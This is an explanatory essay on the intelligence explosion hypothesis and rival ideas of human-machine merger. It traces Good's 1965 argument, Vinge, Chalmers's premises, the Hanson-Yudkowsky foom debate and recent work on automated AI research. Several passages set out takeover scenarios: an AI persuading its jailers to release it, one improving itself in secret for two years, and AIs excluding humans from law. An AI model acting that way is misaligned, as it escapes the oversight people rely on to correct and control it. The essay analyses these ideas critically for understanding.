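# The Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis and Rival Visions of Human-Machine Merger

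## What the intelligence explosion and human-machine merger claim

According to the intelligence explosion hypothesis, a machine better than people at designing machines could build an even better one, which could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. The statistician I. J. Good put the argument in this form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Human-machine merger is a family of ideas about the same future, in which people join with the machines. They might use devices in the brain, move their minds onto computers, or work in groups with AI systems.

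Both ideas involve machines that surpass human intelligence. Good used the term "ultraintelligent machine" for a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Most writers now use "superintelligence" for much the same thing, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. A topic page from IEEE, the engineers' association, points out that the words "nearly all" matter because they exclude systems that beat people only at a limited set of tasks. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat is therefore not a superintelligence. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggested a gap between superintelligence and humans at least as wide as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse.

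### How developers make an AI model

Whether machines could take over designing machines depends on what that work involves. Today's leading systems are built on general-purpose AI models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then write text, produce images or operate a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of developing one.

Developers choose a design, usually a neural network, which has many layers of simple connected units and a number (a "weight") for the strength of each connection. They collect and clean the training data. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and the training software adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model by rewarding good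 outputs and penalising bad ones, using human raters or, in fields like mathematics and programming, automatic checks. They alternate this with tests until the model meets their specification. They then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters, and deploy it to customers or their own staff. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

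Much of this work is done at a keyboard, and machines already do some of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. They also describe an early trial in which an automated pipeline came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. In post-training, developers increasingly replace human-made examples with synthetic data generated by algorithms or simulations.

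Other parts are harder to automate or speed up. A large training run can take three months or more, whether a person or an AI starts it. GPT-6, OpenAI's recent model, still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can complete, though they may need hours or days. The company completes the feedback loop by deploying the finished model internally, where it can start work on its successor almost at once. A better chip usually requires years of manufacturing and construction before it can be used, so Chan and colleagues concentrate on software.

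*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes two readings of these developments. Some people see the early stages of the loop that Good described. Others see ordinary tools inside a process that humans run, comparable to spreadsheets replacing paper. The comparison is partly fair, but a spreadsheet mostly just speeds up accounting, whereas an AI system that helps AI researchers work faster speeds up the development of AI itself. How much that matters depends on what share of the researchers' work the system does.

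### Machines that improve machines

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the term very broadly, including loops where humans still do almost all the work, loops where AI does all of it, and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. The term therefore implies nothing about speed. For example, engineers have long used computers with better chips to design the next chips, and this is not usually called an explosion.

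An intelligence explosion is the fast case, in which the loop compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, describe how this could happen. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it again. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, the chips that one leading developer already has could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

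Several frictions work against the loop. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, experiments need chips and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some steps simply take time. People disagree about whether the loop would overcome these frictions, and for how long.

The intelligence explosion hypothesis combines two claims, that progress in machine intelligence would accelerate and that machines would surpass people. The second could be true without the first, because machines that improved at a steady rate would still overtake people eventually, though with more warning. Doubting the explosion is therefore not in itself a reason to doubt superintelligence.

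The loop's speed depends partly on its generation time, the time from one system to the successor it helps build. A radish breeder can try a new cross within months, but an apple breeder must wait years for a seedling to fruit, however well the parents were chosen. In Ord's analysis, growth cannot approach infinity within a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

Mathematicians call growth of that kind a singularity. Chalmers illustrates it with an old argument about computer speed. Suppose machines design their own processors, and speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, and so on, with each interval half the last. The intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit into that time. Chalmers adds that physics would stop the process somewhere, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite.

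"Technological singularity" more loosely means a point, hoped for or feared, after which people can no longer predict technological change. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge did much to popularize the phrase. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described it as the point "where our models must be discarded". A singularity in this sense does not require any quantity to become infinite. Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion, so the meaning depends on the writer.

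Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. Writers describe it by its speed and by how many actors take part. A takeoff that lasted twenty years and involved dozens of companies would leave room for elections, lawsuits and changes of plan, while one that lasted two weeks inside a single company would leave almost none. AI News (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as writing that "the takeoff has started".

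### People as part of what grows

A merger is any arrangement in which human and machine intelligence form one working system. It builds on an older and more modest aim, intelligence amplification, which means giving people better tools and interfaces to increase what they can do, rather than building minds that work without people. A driver using a navigation app is a small example. Vinge thought that a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. He suspected that amplification was a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in the human half of the team.

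Merger comes in three versions, which differ in what happens to the human body.

In the implant version of merger, people keep their brains and add a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals to it, or both. A device that reads signals can let a paralysed patient move a cursor on a screen by trying to move a hand. Advocates of merger want a far richer connection, in which the person thinks with the machine much as one part of the brain works with another.

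Uploading, also called whole brain emulation, means running a working copy of a particular human brain on a computer, so that the biological brain is no longer needed. Chalmers describes one method in which technicians freeze a brain, analyse it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the record into a computer model. He also considers replacing neurons one at a time in a living person. The copy could run faster than the original, and engineers could enhance it.

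Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect a hybrid society in which intelligence grows as a city does, through interactions among billions of people and a far larger number of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. This society requires no surgery or scanning. Its basic unit is the centaur, a team or composite actor made up of humans and AI systems. For example, a lawyer forms a centaur with a dozen agents when she sends them to search case law and then argues from what they find. Other centaurs might consist of one AI serving many people, or of many people and many AIs in groups that keep changing. A person might belong to several in a day.

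Keeping such a society in order requires what Evans and colleagues call institutional alignment. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to act as people intend, and the main method so far has been to correct each model in training, with human raters rewarding the answers they prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and doubt that it can scale to billions of agents. Institutional alignment adds roles, rules and mutual checks to keep agents in line. Their example is a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles regardless of who fills them. Similarly, *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, also from 2026, treats safety as a property of the institutions that agents inhabit, not only of individual models.

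An objection to one version of merger often doesn't apply to the others. The difficulty of placing electrodes in living tissue is a problem for implants but not for uploading. Anyone who believes that only biological brains can be conscious has a strong reason to refuse an upload, but could still work with AI agents. The suspicion that the human in a centaur, or human-AI team, contributes little is a serious problem for the hybrid society. It is less of a problem for an upload, which runs on the same kind of hardware as the AIs it competes with.

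Advocates do not always distinguish between the versions either. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman counted both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot as forms of merger, and thought the process had begun some years earlier with phones and social media feeds. This definition is so broad that the forecast is very hard to get wrong.

### Chalmers's four outcomes

Chalmers lists four options for people if machines far more intelligent than them come to exist: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, people have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps with one side living in a virtual world of its own. Under inferiority, people and machines share a world, and people are the lesser party. Under integration, people become superintelligent themselves.

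Chalmers reaches integration by elimination. He dismisses extinction without discussion. He sees isolation as a cultural and technological retreat that many people would dislike. Inferiority may not be workable, because the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than human brains, and it could take the significance out of human lives. He grants that it would look better if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still much prefer to be their peer. That leaves integration, which means enhancing the brain, or emulating it and enhancing the emulation. To keep pace with nonbiological systems in the long run, he thinks, people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely.

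In this argument, merger is a response to the intelligence explosion, because superintelligence is coming and joining it is the best option humans have left. Altman argued for merger in the same way in 2017, reasoning that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario".

Merger can also be a rival forecast. Chalmers allows that greater-than-human intelligence might first arrive through enhanced human brains. Evans and colleagues go much further, saying that the picture of a single machine raising itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong" in its most basic assumption. The two uses of merger need different evidence. Merger as an answer is urgent only if machines are likely to advance rapidly without people, while merger as a forecast requires that they won't, or at least that people will be part of whatever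 advances.

The hybrid society fits the four outcomes badly because its human members keep ordinary brains and do not become superintelligent, but they are not shut out either. The group as a whole achieves something like integration if the humans set the aims and can catch errors. But if the agents do the work and the humans only give formal approval, the outcome is still inferiority.

### Who holds which position

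The dates in the table are forecasts of different events. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularized the term "singularity", gave one date for human-level AI and a later one for merger (Fortune, 2026).

| Position | Main holder | Stated | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ultraintelligent machine sets off an explosion | Good | 1965 | Such a machine before 2000 |
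| Superhuman intelligence arrives, through AI or amplification | Vinge | 1993 | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| Humans and computers merge | Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI about 2029, merger about 2045 |
| People should integrate, by enhancement or uploading | Chalmers | 2010 | Human-level AI before 2100, at odds somewhat better than even |
| Merger is the best case for humanity | Altman | 2017 | Already under way |
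| Automated AI research could set off an explosion | Chan and colleagues | 2026 | No date for an explosion; on tentative extrapolations, AI does months-long research projects by mid-2028 |
| Intelligence grows through a hybrid society | Evans and colleagues | 2026 | Already under way |

The date Good predicted has passed, and the period Vinge predicted is nearly over. Proponents also don't always fit neatly into one position. The Nation (2026) sets Altman's essay on merger beside a May 2026 message in which he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". That wording fits intelligence amplification, but OpenAI's models already help to build their successors.

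One of the three questions that divide these positions is whether each round of improvement makes the next come faster, and if so, for how long. Chan and colleagues think preliminary evidence points to a possible intelligence explosion, while Ord finds the most extreme kind of growth harder to reach than recent models imply.

Another question is what role humans would keep. Evans and colleagues insist that people remain in the loop, but Chalmers's worry about speed suggests that an unenhanced person might remain there in name only. Anyone proposing a merger has to explain what the human part would contribute once the machine part is better at nearly everything.

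The remaining question, about misuse and institutions, would matter even if the other two had reassuring answers. Chan and colleagues warn that states, companies and branches of government can restrain one another only as long as none of them is far more intelligent and capable than the rest. Merger does not obviously solve this problem. One of Vinge's early readers pointed out that amplifying individual humans "creates a rather sinister elite", and the safety of a hybrid society depends on the courts, auditors and rules that people manage to build for it.

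## Good's argument of 1965 and its forerunners

Fourteen years before Good's argument, Alan Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) argued that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave the talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester. Good knew him well. According to a career summary from Virginia Tech, where Good later taught, he was the main statistician under Turing, and then under two other chiefs, at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre.

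The word "singularity" came from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend von Neumann. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958) recounts a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam does not make clear which of them used the word, and the passage does not mention thinking machines. Vinge thought von Neumann had normal progress in mind, whereas Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Ulam's recollection is therefore weak evidence that von Neumann anticipated Good.

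### The 1959 report

Good himself wrote the clearest forerunner of his 1965 argument. In December 1958 he lectured at IBM on the perceptron, a machine of artificial nerve cells that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to tell shapes apart without precise programming. In the published version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he was unenthusiastic about Rosenblatt's mathematics but credited him with choosing a good name. On the last page, he considered what would happen if somebody succeeded.

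Good wrote that once people design a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly occur. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. He thought the result could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, in his view, would be to give them the aim of serving human beings, but he did not say who would do this or how.

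Two other ideas in the report matter for the later argument. Good defined learning as changing a procedure in the light of experience so that it tends to improve. The method for making those changes is itself a procedure, which he called type II, and a system could learn to improve that too, and so on at higher levels. A single machine could thus improve itself without building a successor.

He also guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a "critical size". If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. Good wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

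### The argument step by step

The 1965 paper grew out of talks that Good gave in 1962 and 1963. For the explosion he cited three earlier pieces of his own, the oldest a book review from 1951. The argument itself takes up only a few lines, which come to this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
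3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines would be better designers still, and could take the same step again.
5. Therefore there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good does not state the fourth step, though he remarks elsewhere in the paper that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones. The third step needs another premise, because a machine that designs better than people might still not be able to improve on its own design. The premise is that people designed the first machine, so anything that designs better than they do should be able to produce a better one.

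That is reasonable if people built the first machine through skill, but less so if they got there by luck or by copying. Good recognized in 1959 that people might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it, and that wiring a network at random might solve some design problems by avoiding them. A machine built in either way would be weaker evidence of what a superior designer could add.

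Part of the conclusion is also true by definition, because a machine that far surpasses every person has already left human intelligence behind before it designs anything. The idea of an explosion adds the claim that the gap would keep growing, and fast. The five steps don't include the claim that anyone will build such a machine. Good made that claim separately in his conclusions, where he called it "more probable than not" that one would be built within the twentieth century.

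### The docile machine

Good concluded from the intelligence explosion that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit this condition. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, for example, ends the passage with a full stop after "need ever make", so the claim reads as unconditional.

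The condition is demanding. The machine has to know how people could control it and be willing to tell them truthfully, and they have to be able to recognise a good answer. Its advice is valuable only if it is already docile, because otherwise people have no reason to trust it. In 1959 Good had wanted people to give the machines the right aim, but by 1965 he was relying on the first machine to tell people how to control it.

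Good's condition that the first machine tell us how to control it does not obviously cover its successors. Good declined to guess what principles ultraintelligent designers would devise. Instructions for controlling the first machine might not work on a successor built on principles that no human understands, so each generation would have to give honest instructions for its own control.

### Survival, and a price in Keyneses

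Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He hardly argues for this claim, and he does not name the danger that makes early construction so important. He says later that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that machines might solve the social problems they create as well as those created by "microbes and men".

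Good tried to put a price on the ultraintelligent machine. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good suggested valuing the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He doubted that anyone would raise more than £100 million, a thousandth of a Keynes, to build it. On those figures, the money would be well spent even if the chance of success were one in a billion.

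But Good had also written that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine's value might be negative. This undoes the calculation, because if success could be as bad as it could be good, a small chance of success is also a small chance of an enormous loss, and multiplying by a megakeynes increases the expected loss as well as the expected gain. Good mentioned that the human race might become redundant, and he asked whether a machine could feel pain and whether people should dismantle one once it became obsolete. He left all of these questions open.

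### A design borrowed from the brain

Most of the paper is about how such a machine might work. Good started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that an idea corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of nerve cells that become active together. Good added subassemblies, smaller groups that several assemblies share. Shared subassemblies explain how one thought leads to another, and how a person can recognise a cow from different clues on different days. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network that worked along these lines.

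The network would have millions of units working at the same time. Good suggested connecting them with tiny short-range radios, where more accurate tuning would mean a stronger connection. The network would learn from reward and punishment, as a child does. Each time a connection contributed to a success, it would have a small chance of moving up one step in strength, and a connection that stayed idle for long enough would have a small chance of moving down. The chances had to be small, or the strengths would change too quickly for the machine to be useful.

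Good also wanted the machine to store meanings instead of sentences. He reasoned that if people can express each idea in 100 ways, a memory that stored every wording separately would need 100 times as many entries, and 10,000 links instead of one to connect two ideas. He also valued fluency in ordinary language because it would let the instructor teach the machine rapidly and later let the machine teach the instructor.

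Like the machine Good described, today's leading models are large neural networks that learn partly from reward and are fluent in ordinary language. They don't use the radios or subassemblies he proposed. Good said his design was speculation, not a blueprint, and his argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on any particular design.

### People and machines in the meantime

Good wrote that until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, perhaps the best intellectual work would come from people and machines in a very close relationship. He noted that others called this relationship "symbiotic", a word the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had used in a 1960 paper, but he preferred "biomechanical". His colleague Max Newman had suggested in 1946 that a mathematician might use an electronic computer as "rough paper". Good thought a chess player could already do the same, and would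 do far better with programs designed from the start for close teamwork.

In such a team, the machine does routine calculation quickly and accurately, and the human supplies imagination. Good questioned how long this division would last. He pointed out that much of what looks like imagination in chess can be reduced to routine, and that an idea that takes imagination in an amateur is routine for a master. He thought something similar was true of other kinds of thinking. If he was right, the human share of the work shrinks each time somebody works out how to reduce more of the imaginative part to routine.

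Good expected that by about 1980 the achievements of the human-machine partnership would encourage donors to fund further development, and so to fund the machine that would replace the partnership.

### What the argument leaves out

Good's reasoning supports the claim that a better designer could design something better, but it doesn't establish how much better. Suppose the first machine improves on its maker's best work by 10 points on some scale, the second adds 5 points, the third 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than the last, as Good requires, yet the total gain never reaches 20 points. An explosion requires the gains to stay large from one round to the next, and Good gave no argument that they would.

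Good gave no timetable for the rounds either. Designing a machine is an intellectual activity, but building one also takes parts, money and time. Good expected the design to come from successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment, and an experiment does not finish sooner because a more intelligent designer proposed it. In 1985 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff tried to calculate the pace.

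A machine also has to know when it has made progress. In 1959 Good asked how a machine could recognise that it had improved its own methods of classification. For simple data, such as points that fall into clusters, he could point to a formula. For more general material he had no good criterion and relied on a preference for simple hypotheses. The problem is harder for a machine that designs its successor, because it must judge abilities it does not have.

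The definition of ultraintelligence is also a problem because it treats "all the intellectual activities" as a single thing that a machine either surpasses or doesn't, while real machines are better at some activities than others. A program might write better code than any engineer and still choose poor experiments. It wouldn't meet Good's definition, so his argument doesn't cover it, though it might speed up AI research a good deal. A machine that was superb at designing machines and hopeless at everything else could even start the loop of self-improvement without being ultraintelligent.

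On the size of the gains, Good could have replied that evolution, which he called wasteful and blind, had produced the human brain, so there was little reason to think the brain was near any limit. He expected electronic parts to work perhaps a million times as fast as nerve cells. B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that anyone who could build such a machine could, he thought it fairly probable, get ultraintelligence for double the cost. He came no closer than this to estimating how hard it would be to go beyond human intelligence, and he offered no calculation to support it.

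Good had the idea of critical size to address speed. He could have said that very few rounds of improvement are needed, because his machine far surpasses everyone from the outset. People would then be left behind even if improvement stopped after one or two generations. This is his best reply, but it defends the rest of his argument by giving up the claim that there would be an explosion.

### The failed date

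The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. Good's earlier guess was also wrong. In 1959 he had estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989.

These misses count against Good's judgement of how hard the machine would be to build. They count less against the explosion argument, which sets no date and only describes what would follow if somebody built the machine. A single miss does not badly discredit even the forecast, since "more probable than not" allows a large chance of being wrong. But the delay does not support the explosion argument either, because nobody has yet tested the argument on a machine that meets the definition.

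The idea of critical size has fared worse. Good thought a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was nearly good enough to set off the explosion. AI models have been useful well short of that point, notably to the companies that build them. So far, the transition has been closer to the long one Good hoped for in 1959 than to the sudden one he feared.

### Good's change of mind

Late in life Good seems to have reversed his view of human survival. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the documentary filmmaker James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, describes a short biography that Good wrote of himself in the third person. He submitted it in connection with his 1998 Computer Pioneer Award, which the IEEE Computer Society also records. In it he recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, which he said he had written during the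 Cold War, and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. Barrat got his copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and longtime friend. Before she found the document, she had told Barrat that Good had changed his mind. The account therefore rests on a written statement and on Pendleton's memory, but both reached the public through Barrat. He gets at least one detail wrong, dating Good's work on the perceptron for IBM to 1960, more than a year after the lecture. That error is no reason to doubt a direct quotation, though a published copy of the whole statement would be better evidence.

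Barrat, who had previously counted Good among the optimists, calls the change a U-turn, but Good's other writings make it look more gradual. He had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959, and in 1965 he had left open whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected the machine within a few decades, stressed its dangers along with its promise, and proposed an association to deal with them. By 1998 he had changed his mind about which outcome was more likely, because of rivalry between countries rather than the machine's design.

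## How the argument developed from Vinge to the AI laboratories

Good's argument depended on one kind of machine, which nobody had come close to building by 1993. That year Vinge described four ways to reach superhuman intelligence, only one of which was a machine like Good's. A computer might "wake up" with superhuman intelligence, or a large network might do so together with its users. Interfaces might tie people to computers so closely that the users themselves counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

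Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. But the first three depend largely on better hardware, and a disappointment there would delay them all, so their number gives less support than it appears to. His thirty-year forecast also depended on hardware, since he drew it mainly from the steady improvement of computers over the previous few decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

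Vinge also described what would happen without an intelligence explosion. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A few suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the computers of the day might be less powerful than the brain by a factor of ten billion. If they were right, Vinge expected computers to become very powerful but hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design.

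Vinge distinguished a mind that is merely faster than a human one from a mind that is better, which Good had not done. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after experiencing a thousand years. He thought most speculation about superintelligence imagined only the faster kind. Even that kind worried him, because he argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would eventually persuade them to open the door.

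### Seed AI

In *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, described how an intelligence explosion might start from a program much less capable than Good's machine. A seed AI is a program designed to understand and modify its own workings, using each improvement to make the next. It can begin well below human level at most things if it is good enough at reprogramming itself.

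Running a program on itself isn't enough to produce runaway improvement. An optimizing compiler, for example, rewrites other programs to run faster. A programmer can run it on its own code and get a faster compiler, but the new compiler applies the same optimizations, so a second round gains nothing. A seed AI has to get better at finding improvements, and whether any program could keep doing that became the subject of a long argument in 2008.

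### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts from late 2008 in which Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued about "foom", their word for an AI improving itself very rapidly. It also includes a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost without precedent. They disagreed about whether a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and judged that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

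Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, seeking investment. It has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another, and it plans to keep improving them in private until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson then gave the closest real case he knew. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate a computer mouse to an audience that had never seen one, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood the power of computers earlier and better than almost anyone. Yet in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and his team dispersed. It had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson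 concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky found the comparison between a computer mouse and a self-improving AI flabbergasting, because Engelbart's tools left his engineers' brains unchanged. In Yudkowsky's account, nearly all progress so far has likewise left the process behind it unchanged. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, but its products did not redesign natural selection, except in rare cases such as the invention of sex. People produced science and writing, which improved how they think but did not change the brain itself. An AI that could rewrite all of its own code would have no such fixed part. It would get nowhere below some threshold of ability, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain, but above that threshold each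 gain would help produce the next.

His evidence that the gains would be large came mostly from human evolution. Human brains are similar in design to chimpanzee brains and about four times the volume, yet only humans build rockets. Evolution also did not seem to need exponentially more time for each step towards the human brain. He inferred that returns to better minds do not diminish up to the human level, and because human thinking has so many flaws, he saw no reason for returns to collapse just beyond it. Hanson replied that someone can know a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. This is a fair reply, since visible flaws are evidence that a mind can be improved, but not of how quickly a designer could improve it.

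Hanson estimated that the next jump in growth might leave the world economy doubling every week to month. He based this on four earlier jumps, which he dated to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. But he doubted that the growth would happen inside one project. Farming and industry had spread with much less domination by a single winner than the earliest life had, and he attributed this mainly to leaks of information. Competitors copy one another, buy parts from one another and share technical standards, so the leader's discoveries soon spread to the rest.

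By the end Hanson thought the dispute came down to "architecture", the basic design of a mind, and "content", the many smaller, modular things it contains. He thought that if AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, a whole industry can grow quickly together, and one firm is unlikely to get far ahead of the others. To win alone, a firm would need many powerful discoveries about architecture in quick succession. Hanson calculated that even twenty such insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would make it only about a million times more effective, far short of what it would need to take over the world. He had seen no sign of such a series in AI research, only endless variations on a few recycled designs. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought that intelligence was mostly architecture, and that architecture consisted mostly of deep insights.

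Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about method. Hanson relied on ideas that economists had tested for decades on other growing systems, and complained that Yudkowsky had invented his own. Yudkowsky answered that all the economists' data came from a world in which human brains ran at a constant speed. The trend in computer chips, for instance, depends on how fast engineers think, so he argued that it could not show what would happen if they thought a million times faster. Hanson thought it too easy to choose two things that speed each other up, leave out everything that slows them down, and derive infinite growth. Both criticisms were sound, but neither man had a better method.

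Timing mattered less to Yudkowsky's argument than the word "foom" suggests. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, he described an AI's rise over weeks or hours. But he also wrote during the debate that his argument would work just as well if the rise took two years. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after the first year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping such a secret for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard-of.

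Yudkowsky's strongest point applied even if no AI outran the others. The AIs together could still outrun humanity, he wrote, and they might then agree to exclude slow and defenceless humans from the legal system. Hanson answered that the AIs would need laws and property rights to keep peace among themselves, and that removing one group's rights would endanger everybody's. So an intelligence explosion spread across many AIs is safe for people only if Hanson is right about institutions as well as about growth.

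Events since then have favoured neither man on every point. Hanson admired Cyc, a large database of common-sense facts entered by hand, and expected AIs to make good use of it well before they could use ordinary human writing. Language models instead came to use ordinary writing first. Yudkowsky expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry, but the leading models now come from large companies in close competition, which looks more like what Hanson expected. The main question remains unsettled, because Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens after an AI can greatly improve itself without people, and no one has yet shown a system that can.

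### Chalmers's premises and defeaters

Chalmers gave the argument a form in which critics could say exactly which part they rejected. In Chalmers's terms, AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is superintelligence. The argument then has three premises:

1. Before long there will be AI, unless a defeater intervenes.
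2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, unless a defeater intervenes.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, unless a defeater intervenes.

Chalmers concluded that there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, a much more cautious timeline than Vinge's. To support his first premise, he argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone, so a critic who thinks a computer can never be conscious can still accept the argument.

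A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. It might be a disaster such as nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a deliberate effort to prevent the research. Here Chalmers departed from Vinge, who held that if the singularity can happen, it will. Vinge thought that the military and economic advantages of automation were so great that banning it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. Chalmers's conclusion leaves open the possibility that people will decide to stop the research.

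The definition limits what counts as a defeater, because the argument would be trivially true if every possible failure counted. But Chalmers admitted that it is not clear whether a shortage of resources counts. If an AI could design its successor but could not get the chips to test it, a defender could call the shortage a defeater and keep the third premise, while a critic could say that the AI never had the capacity. Much of the current debate about an intelligence explosion is about this sort of shortage.

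The argument also assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems. In a piece published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained after a talk that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's published article does define them, but only by comparison with people, and it adopts a single scale of intelligence as a simplifying assumption. Good's definition had also treated intelligence as a single thing.

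### Returns on thinking

The argument depends most on the premise that AI+ will lead to AI++. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky framed this step as a question about returns on investment. If an AI uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, how much does it gain, and can it use that gain to improve itself further?

He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. If each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, the reaction dies away, and if more than one, it grows. The average in Fermi's reactor was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If the neutrons released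 immediately had been enough to produce the same average on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew all this in advance, but nobody knows the corresponding figure for an AI.

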